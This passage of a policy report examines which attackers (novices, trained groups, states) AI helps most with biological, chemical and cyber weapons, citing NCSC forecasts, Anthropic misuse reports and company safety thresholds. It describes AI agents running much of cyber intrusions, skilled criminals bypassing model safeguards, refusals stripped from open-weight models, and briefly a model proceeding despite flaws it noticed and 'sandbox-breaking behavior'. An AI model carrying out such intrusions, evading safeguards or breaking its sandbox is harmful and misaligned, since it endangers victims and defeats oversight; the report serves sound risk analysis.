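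Secrecy would make this worse. A model trained on a programme's records would learn from any faked results in them, as there were in the Soviet programme. The model would be most useful if it drew on data from every laboratory, but then anyone with full access could learn what the programme had tried to keep separate. Leaders would have to choose between a better model and tighter secrecy, and the history of these programmes suggests that many would choose secrecy.

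These gains matter only if a government decides to pursue the weapons. That decision depends on political will, strategy and tolerance for risk, and the experts in Bajema and Zarka's study mostly didn't think AI changes it for biological weapons. But the study also lists weakening international controls, the revival of state programmes and arms races among the relevant factors. A government that believes a rival is using AI to build new weapons may start its own programme, even if the rival has gained very little.

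### Less capable states

Bajema and Zarka sometimes group less capable states with non-state actors, because AI mainly helps both groups find information and understand standard methods. Like mid-tier groups, these states have a lot to learn, but they have much better facilities. In the worked example, a well-resourced organisation gained about twice as many percentage points as a mid-tier group.

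According to the study, AI could help states new to nuclear weapons sort through scientific literature, learn from existing designs and automate error-prone manufacturing steps. They could gain more if they obtained another country's secret data, perhaps through AI-assisted hacking, but they would still need fissile material.

AI might also help state programmes by pointing out flawed plans, such as Iraq's plan for a weapon based on a toxin that takes decades to cause cancer. A current chatbot could identify that flaw in seconds if somebody asked. But an outside team that tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that the model often identified flaws built into a request and proceeded anyway. An official who asked such a model to improve the Iraqi proposal might have received a more polished version of the same bad idea. A chatbot also can't protect a scientist who is afraid to tell a dictator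 that the work is going badly.

A private organisation with similar money and experts would be in a weaker position than a state, because it can't buy through government ministries and the police may raid its premises. A state can also keep a project going through years of failure, so it has more time to benefit from gradual improvements in AI. No public trial has tested how much AI helps either kind of organisation, and the historical cases all predate modern AI.

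### What Anthropic has said about this tier

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs", but added that ruling this out was "less clear" than it would like. A model that could give such help would have required stronger safeguards. Zhang cites the case as an example of a company unable to rule out such help, but does not mention that Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold.

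The uncertainty comes partly from the tests, most of which Anthropic designs to rule out a danger. A model that does badly is probably below the threshold, but one that does well could be on either side of it. Opus 4.6 did so well on the automated tests for this level that Anthropic could no longer learn much from them, so it relied on trials with people and on expert reviewers.

In one trial, people who used the model for a creative biology task did about twice as well as those without it, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. In the virus-protocol trial, the protocols written with Opus 4.6 still contained critical failures. Anthropic cited these failures as a reason for its decision.

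Neither trial resembled a state programme, which would have years, laboratories and hundreds of staff. Anthropic also said it had a limited understanding of the threat actors and the capabilities that matter to them, partly because it lacks access to restricted information. Governments may know much more about these programmes, but a company can't design a reliable test for an actor it knows so little about.

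Four months later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged the model too weak at developing new ideas and recovering from serious mistakes to replace most world-class experts. But it thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on new biological weapons and materially improve the team's chances of success.

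This statement is stronger than the one about Opus 4.6, but the two aren't directly comparable because the February threshold concerned state programmes and the June one concerned whether a model could replace scarce experts. "Well-resourced" could also describe a non-state organisation.

The evidence for the June statement is indirect. Anthropic considered the rice exercise its strongest single sign that the model might replace scarce experts, and also relied on the biological design tests. Several expert reviewers said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. The closest thing to a hostile team in Anthropic's tests was a group of three, so the company was extrapolating from small exercises to large organisations. This seems reasonable, since large organisations could test and correct the model's work, but nobody has observed the effect in one.

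Safeguards may also affect the tiers differently. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Everyone else gets Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying weights but extra filters that block risky biology requests or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting the unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe states are currently prioritising this, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market.

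Most comparisons between tiers, including the worked example, assume that everyone uses equally capable AI. If a state can steal or build a model that a mid-tier group can't get, those comparisons underestimate what the state gains relative to the group.

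## Does the same ranking hold for cyber attacks?

In the worked example, novices gained little from AI because they still failed at the physical steps. Cyber attacks have hardly any physical steps. The attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, and an AI agent can do much of the rest. If physical steps are what hold novices back, AI should help low-skilled attackers far more with hacking than with weapons.

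Removing the two physical steps from the worked example shows how much the ranking might change. With the same invented chances for the two knowledge steps, AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 36%, a group's from 16% to 64% and a state's from 90% to 96%. The group still gains the most per attempt, but only 48 percentage points compared with the novice's 35. Novices would account for most of the extra successes if they outnumbered groups by more than about 1.4 to 1, whereas with the physical steps included they would have to outnumber them by more than 550 to 1.

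### What British officials expected

In January 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published the clearest official ranking in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It sorted attackers into three categories. The top category is highly capable states. The middle includes less capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised crime groups. The bottom includes opportunistic criminals, less-skilled hackers for hire, and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause.

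NCSC then rated how much AI would help each category over the next two years. Its grades, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Activity | Highly capable states | Middle category | Less-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching a target) | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Tricking people and getting passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
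| Making malicious software and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others in a network) | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

This is nearly the opposite of the mid-tier argument. Less-skilled attackers alone get the top grade for the first two activities, and the middle category never outscores both of the others. But the middle category is very broad, so an organised crime group might gain more than the category's grades suggest.

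NCSC expected less-skilled attackers to improve a lot, but "from a low base", so their large relative uplift may be a small absolute one. It still thought highly capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations.

NCSC wrote that any uplift in making malicious software would probably go only to attackers who were already capable, yet it graded the uplift for the least skilled attackers as moderate. This is probably because NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, so novices could benefit from AI without being able to use it well themselves.

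NCSC forecast that cyber attacks would increase in number and impact up to 2025, mostly through better versions of familiar methods. It thought more advanced uses of AI would need money, expertise and good training data, and were unlikely before 2025. It assumed no breakthrough in AI, and acknowledged that these resources might matter less as better models spread.

In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* extended the forecast. NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would exploit the full potential of AI in advanced operations. Nearly everyone else would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Skilled criminals would bypass the safeguards on those models and sell the results as a service, which would help novices with opportunistic information gathering and disruption, again from a low base. NCSC thought fully automated advanced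 attacks were unlikely by 2027, but it also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

### What attackers did

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its AI programming tool. It disclosed the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the break-ins succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

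NCSC was right that a state would be among the first to do this, but the group managed it with a commercial model and open-source tools, without the special resources that NCSC had emphasised. It came fairly close to automating a whole attack, though people still set the strategy and directed the final theft of data.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much wider range of attackers. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malicious software, while only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. The lateral movement figure fits NCSC's low grades for that activity, but the malicious software figure suggests that NCSC underestimated how much attackers would want AI's help in making tools.

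Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model could contribute and the actual or possible harm. The Chinese espionage group scored 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. After the researchers removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between the two was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. They infer that the people who get the most uplift aren't necessarily the most skilled. But a risk score doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what these people could have done without Claude. Claude also graded their skill from their prompts and use of tools, and the errors in those grades usually make a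 correlation look weaker than it is.

More detailed cases were available by September 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including these four.

| Who | What they did with AI's help |
|---|---|
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations, and built a search service that exposed the personal data of people linked to a political movement |
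| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours; through another victim, took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations, and found more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a single month |
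| An operator linked to the Russian state | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, and automatically rebuilt its malicious software when security products detected it |

Anthropic concludes that state and non-state attackers now have access to the same advanced capabilities and differ in intent rather than sophistication. It says that methods like those of the 2025 espionage group had spread to every class of attacker it investigated less than a year after it disclosed them. If so, NCSC's expectation that only highly capable states would fully exploit AI was soon out of date.

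These cases are better evidence about trained individuals than about novices. Both undergraduates were studying computing and communications, and one had been an intern at a security company. The hacktivist built custom scanning software and exploited an undocumented flaw with Claude's help, but Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled this person was beforehand. The ShinyHunters affiliates are the clearest sign of AI replacing skill, since Anthropic found that such operators often didn't understand the systems they had broken into and left the details to the model. But they still belonged to a criminal network experienced in selling stolen data and extorting victims.

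### More attacks or better attackers?

British officials describe the change more modestly. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise partly to cheap open models, illegal resellers and widely available software for running AI agents. But it said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them only what a typical attacker could already get.

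This can be reconciled with Anthropic's account, because Anthropic also found that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique. AI mostly supplied labour, so that one person could do what used to take a team. Suppose a hacker has a one-in-three chance of breaking into any given target, with or without AI. If AI lets them attack 40 targets instead of 4, the expected number of break-ins rises tenfold, from about 1.3 to 13, even though the relative uplift per attempt is 1, meaning no improvement.

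The size of the gain is unknown for every tier. Anthropic assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. Its cases are also the most notable ones it found, which it describes as atypical. A novice who asked for help, failed and gave up would probably not appear among them.

An AI developer can see only what people do with its own models. In its commentary on the 832 accounts, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. The NCSC has seen Russian attackers adapt and retrain open-source models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

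A state that does its most advanced work on a private model might use Claude only for routine jobs, and would then look much like a criminal group in Anthropic's records. The missing work could distort the comparison between tiers as well as the totals. AI may really be narrowing the gap between tiers, but Anthropic is poorly placed to see the most advanced work. Also, none of its cyber cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

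Even if capabilities became more equal, the tiers also wouldn't necessarily do equal damage. NCSC's chief executive attributes 75% of cyber attacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Criminals may become a larger part of that threat. NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that by 2028 financially motivated hackers will use AI-powered malicious software against British power stations, airports and hospitals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

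### Why weapons are different

The cyber cases broadly fit the idea that the need for physical work holds back less capable attackers. In these cases, people working alone or in small groups achieved a lot with AI, whereas in the 2025 laboratory trial AI made no clear difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. The comparison can't isolate the effect of physical work, because hacking differs from weapons work in other ways that also favour less capable attackers.

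Hackers find out quickly whether an attempt worked. Suppose each independent attempt at a difficult step has a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. If an attempt takes ten minutes, an AI agent can make all 14 in under two and a half hours. If it takes a month, because someone has to obtain materials, grow something and test it, 14 attempts take more than a year. GovAI estimates that fewer than one in ten of the people who put in a first month would still be trying by then.

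Hackers can also try many targets. The hacktivist may have failed to get inside 28 organisations, but getting into 14 others was enough to do serious harm. A small group trying to make a weapon usually has to make one long project succeed, because it can't run 42 in parallel and keep the ones that work.

Hacking tools are also easy to copy. A criminal group can sell the same program to a thousand customers, so much of the capability AI adds to mid-tier groups soon reaches novices. Weapons work has no close equivalent. Instructions are as easy to copy as software, but they weren't enough at Stepnogorsk.

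Anthropic's September report also includes five biological cases, which differ from the cyber cases in who was involved and what AI did. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim any of them intended harm. In one case, a researcher planning risky virus experiments exchanged thousands of messages with some of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic judged that the models provided limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour.

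AI agents broke into networks and took the data in the cyber cases, whereas the models in these two biological cases produced plans and text, and people with laboratories would have had to do the remaining work. Most of the scientists had institutional support, and at least three of the five cases involved state-supported work or a national programme. Five selected cases can't show which tier gains most, but they provide no evidence that novices or independent groups are getting the kind of help with biology that hackers get with intrusions.

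The claim that AI helps mid-tier groups most therefore doesn't seem to hold in general. In hacking, NCSC rated AI's help highest for the least skilled, and Anthropic found one-person operations working at a scale that used to need a team. For physical weapons, the claim depends on the physical obstacles staying in place. Laboratory automation could weaken them and make biology somewhat more like hacking, but cells still take time to grow, so a robot can't learn from failure nearly as fast as an agent attacking a computer.

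## Which actors should safety thresholds be written for?

A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which an AI company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. To write one, the company has to decide which actors' gains should trigger those safeguards.

By 21 April 2026, twelve companies had published such policies, and Zhang copied out the phrases in them that describe an attacker. The policies from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe one. The table compares the wording of six other companies with the five tiers. The Anthropic rows use the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, and the other rows use the wording Zhang found in April.

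| Company | Attacker in the policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tiers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | Novice |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People or groups "with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees | Novice; less experienced trained individuals; groups of either |
| Anthropic, higher threshold | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes | Well-resourced organisation; the richest mid-tier groups |
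| OpenAI, lower threshold | "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Novice; less experienced trained individuals |
| OpenAI, higher threshold | "an expert" | Trained individual and above, with no mention of money or colleagues |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | Novice to mid-tier group, with no mention of skill |
| Microsoft | A "medium-skilled" actor with a science education; an expert with PhD-level education | Some novices; trained individual |
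| Meta | Low-, moderate- and high-skilled actors; small cells; well-resourced groups | Novice to well-resourced organisation |

### Who falls between the thresholds?

OpenAI and Anthropic set similar thresholds, with the lower ones covering weaker attackers who make known weapons and the higher ones covering stronger attackers who make new ones. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (uplift) in creating known threats, according to the text quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

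A trained group that wants a known weapon fits neither description well. Suppose five people with relevant doctorates have $100,000 and a rented laboratory. A model might help them a lot, because they can check its answers and act on them. The same model might help science graduates too little to reach the lower threshold, and still be far from replacing a world-leading specialist. If the mid-tier argument is right, groups like this gain the most.

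The gap matters more before a company's models reach its lower threshold, because they could already be helping trained groups. Once the models reach it, the company adds filters that apply to every ordinary user, trained or not.

Google DeepMind and Meta come closest to covering such a group. DeepMind writes that low to medium resourced actors would be likely to get the most uplift, which is close to the mid-tier argument. But it describes these actors only by their resources, and an amateur and a virologist with the same funding would get very different help from a chatbot.

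Smaller attacks can also fall below the thresholds. Anthropic's higher threshold covers weapons that could cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse, and its lower one covers those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A group that used AI to carry out an attack like Aum's sarin attack more competently might not count under either.

No row of the table covers advanced state programmes. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help less advanced ones, which it called "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 the threshold's example had become "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold again, saying only that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern".

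Under the new version, a model reaches the threshold if it can substitute for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A model could therefore make such a team much faster without reaching it. That is why Anthropic could conclude in June that Mythos 5 would significantly help well-resourced attackers but was still below the threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the model would also have been below it under the April wording.

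Top-tier states appear elsewhere in Anthropic's policy, under a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests for this capability only in AI research.

Both companies measure uplift from a fixed date. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is sensible because one that was updated as new models came out would make each new model look harmless. If a rival's chatbot already gave novices most of the help they needed, the next one would seem to add very little, and every company could use its competitors' models to make that argument.

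Vague descriptions of attackers also make it harder for a company to design its tests. Zhang asks how many attempts a test should allow. If the attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem 3% of the time has a 14% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred. A hundred attempts are much more useful to someone with the time and equipment to find out which answer works, but describing an attacker as "well-resourced" isn't enough to decide how many to allow. Magic, a company that makes AI for programmers, is more precise about hacking. Its policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

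### What companies have concluded about their models

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI followed in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

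OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model.

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having reached its lower chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. It reached this conclusion about Mythos 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. It has become less sure that its models fall below CB-2. Anthropic wrote that this was "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it held the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

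Anthropic therefore seems to treat uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. In 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out help to novices. In 2026, despite doubts about CB-2, it has not treated that threshold as reached.

The practical difference may be modest. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and share policy recommendations with governments, and it already limits Mythos models to vetted users. But it also recommends that the whole industry do much more at that point, including making models hard for well-resourced attackers to steal. This would probably mean RAND's fourth security level, which RAND designed to withstand the OC4 attackers described earlier. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting those recommendations alone.

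In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The blogger thezvi agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. In one exercise, 32 participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a problem about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Twenty-seven said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, while their estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

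These numbers are hard to interpret because Anthropic keeps changing the task. Graders of the first rice exercise in June estimated 72.5 working days, but that does not mean Mythos 5.2 is less useful than Mythos 5. Without a stated passing score, a gradual rise in capability might never produce one result that clearly crosses the threshold.

The automated tests have a similar problem. *Review of the CB risk determination* found that the newest test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, so it is older than all the models from that summer and autumn discussed here.

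Thezvi also reports that Anthropic has told investors it has met its threshold for automated AI research, based on the progress it expects rather than on what its current models can do. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry at that threshold include protection against users backed by top-tier states. Its recommendations therefore now cover advanced states because of a finding about AI research rather than weapons.

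### Is the lone novice the wrong target?

Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson criticise the companies' focus on a lone virus terrorist for its choice of weapon as well as its choice of attacker. In the passage Mauroni quotes, they argue that a pandemic virus is a poor stand-in for chemical weapons, explosives or agents that don't spread between people, because each requires different technical steps. Aum's record supports them, since its chemical programme killed people while its biological programme failed. A company that tests only for viruses could miss the kind of attack that groups have shown most interest in.

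Hersman and Nelson want separate tests for these threats. The criticism is partly out of date for Anthropic, which now tests chemistry separately. They also want partnerships in which governments tell companies about dangerous groups and states, and companies explain what their models can do. Mauroni doubts the partnerships will happen. He also thinks Hersman and Nelson, like most people in this debate, overestimate what AI can do for an attacker. In his view, a model might help someone handle and grow an organism, but not obtain the right strain or spread it effectively.

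Other critics say that success by novices comes too late to be a useful warning. Trained people are better able to use a new model, so they are likely to benefit from it before novices do. If a company waits until novices succeed in a laboratory, its models may have been helping trained people for years.

This is a good argument against relying on laboratory trials of novices, but a less convincing criticism of what companies did in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards because they couldn't rule out help to novices, months before the publication of the large trial in which AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished. The novice threshold led them to act early, though possibly on a false alarm. The argument also depends on skill and AI complementing each other, and the evidence for that is mixed.

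Defenders of the novice threshold point out that there are far more novices than experts, so even a small gain for each could matter more in total. They also say that novices are easier to test. The 153 people in the laboratory trial had almost no practical experience, so the researchers could divide them at random and expect two similar groups. Experts vary more, from a researcher three years out of a doctorate to a professor with twenty years in virology, and chance could easily put most of the professors in the same group.

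A crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar one without it, would reduce that problem. The study of novices' written answers used this design with its ten non-technical participants. The two tasks would have to be equally hard, and people might carry over what they learned from the first, but these are familiar problems in experimental design. The difficulty of testing experts is a reason to spend more on the trials, not to leave trained people out of the thresholds.

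The attackers a company plans for also affect how well it protects its models from theft. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the danger at that threshold came from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, more likely through a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. Google DeepMind similarly reasons that the people who would gain most from its models are unlikely to be able to steal them at RAND's OC3 level.

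Both inferences are reasonable if the attacker is a novice, but a company that relied on them would be exposed to a state, or a rich enough cult, that could recruit one of its employees.

One remedy would be to add a threshold for small trained groups making known weapons, and to define the group precisely. In Zhang's grades it might be [S2, P4, C2, I2, F3, T5], which means about four to twelve skilled people with some institutional access, up to $1 million and more than six months. A company could recruit harmless teams that fit this profile and test them with and without a model. Nobody could run such a test for an advanced state programme, so for states it makes more sense to focus on stopping theft and learning what governments know.

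### Matching safeguards to tiers

Thresholds matter because they trigger safeguards, and those safeguards work better against some attackers than others. The table is a rough guide. The work in the last three rows falls mostly to governments and suppliers rather than AI companies.

| Safeguard | Tiers it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and monitoring | Novice | Scientists ask similar questions for good reasons |
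| Verified access | Trained individual | A trusted insider would pass the check |
| DNA synthesis screening | Novice, trained individual, mid-tier group | Irrelevant to chemical weapons; states may not need outside suppliers |
| Export controls | Well-resourced organisation | They delay a programme more often than they stop it |
| Intelligence and policing | Mid-tier group and above | People working alone are harder to notice |

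Refusals are easy to apply to millions of people, but they also block legitimate scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

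Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that Fable still blocks most biology research tasks. If this cut compounds with the earlier one, Fable 5.2 blocks fewer than one biology request for every ten that Fable 5 blocked. That would help biologists greatly if the filters had mostly been blocking harmless questions, but outsiders can't check whether they were.

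Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can catch people whose individual questions seem ordinary. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had blocked the scientists in the biological cases it disclosed in September 2026. These cases slightly support critics of the focus on novices, but they can't show how common each kind of user is, because a scientist's work may look more dangerous than a novice's confused questions.

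Monitoring also works only where a company applies it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic ran these exchanges without its biological weapons filters for 11 months. Most contractors are presumably harmless, but a company that imagines its attacker as an anonymous member of the public may pay too little attention to people it employs.

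Verified access lets a company judge the person asking as well as the question. Biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic (2026), in plans first published in 2024, said it would consider an applicant's overall trustworthiness and whether the intended use was beneficial. Such checks should stop most novices and many independent groups while letting researchers work.

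Vetting would have done little to stop Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right about him, because he had a good professional reason to study anthrax. A state programme could also apply through a genuine research institute, so vetting has to continue after a company grants access.

DNA synthesis screening, in which sellers check their customers and orders, applies to anyone who has to buy synthetic genetic material, whether or not they used AI. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were reassured by a set of safeguards that included screening, but the survey did not separate its effect from the effect of stronger model safeguards. Mauroni also quotes Junaid Nabi, a scientist at RAND, complaining that spending on natural pandemics crowds out the monitoring of synthesis orders and unusual equipment purchases.

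Export controls work better against larger programmes, which need more equipment and often have to buy it abroad. Iraq found ways round some shortages, but such workarounds tend to slow a programme down. Export officials may never notice a lone amateur who makes a few ordinary purchases.

Intelligence work suits groups and states because they have members who talk and buildings that investigators can watch. Mauroni thinks acting against the people behind these threats would be much easier than regulating AI. He may be right about known groups and governments, but police have fewer leads when someone works alone. Refusals and screening help most in those cases.

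### What open-weight release changes

Refusals, monitoring and verified access all depend on a company controlling its model. A company gives up that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own computers. Zhang points out that the company can no longer update the filters, see how people use the model or withdraw access. Users can also remove the model's refusals by training it further.

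Removing safeguards from an open-weight model takes some skill with AI, so a mid-tier group might benefit before most novices do. It could also adapt the model to its own work in private. But people can copy and share modified models, so novices can use one once somebody else has done the technical work. Open weights also defeat the purpose of verified access, because nobody has to apply to use the model.

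Open models are close behind closed ones. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model called gpt-oss-120b after testing how dangerous it might become if someone modified it. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Zhang also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the frontier by six months to a year. On that estimate, open models as capable as Claude Opus 4 should have appeared by May 2026, a year after Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. One as capable as Mythos 5 would appear by June 2027.

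Publishing a model's weights lets researchers examine it directly and adapt it for their own work, and it reduces the power a few companies have over who uses AI. But nobody can reverse the decision, which makes safety harder. If a company discovers that its closed model helps trained groups more than it expected, it can add filters the same day. The developer of an open model has to anticipate the problem before release, including what skilled attackers might do by modifying the model.

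A clear description of the attacker therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones. Yet Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not said publicly whom they are guarding against. British and American government bodies have described restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang found no clear mechanism for deciding when to impose such restrictions. Once the weights are public, governments have to rely on measures that don't depend on the model, such as DNA synthesis screening, export controls and intelligence.
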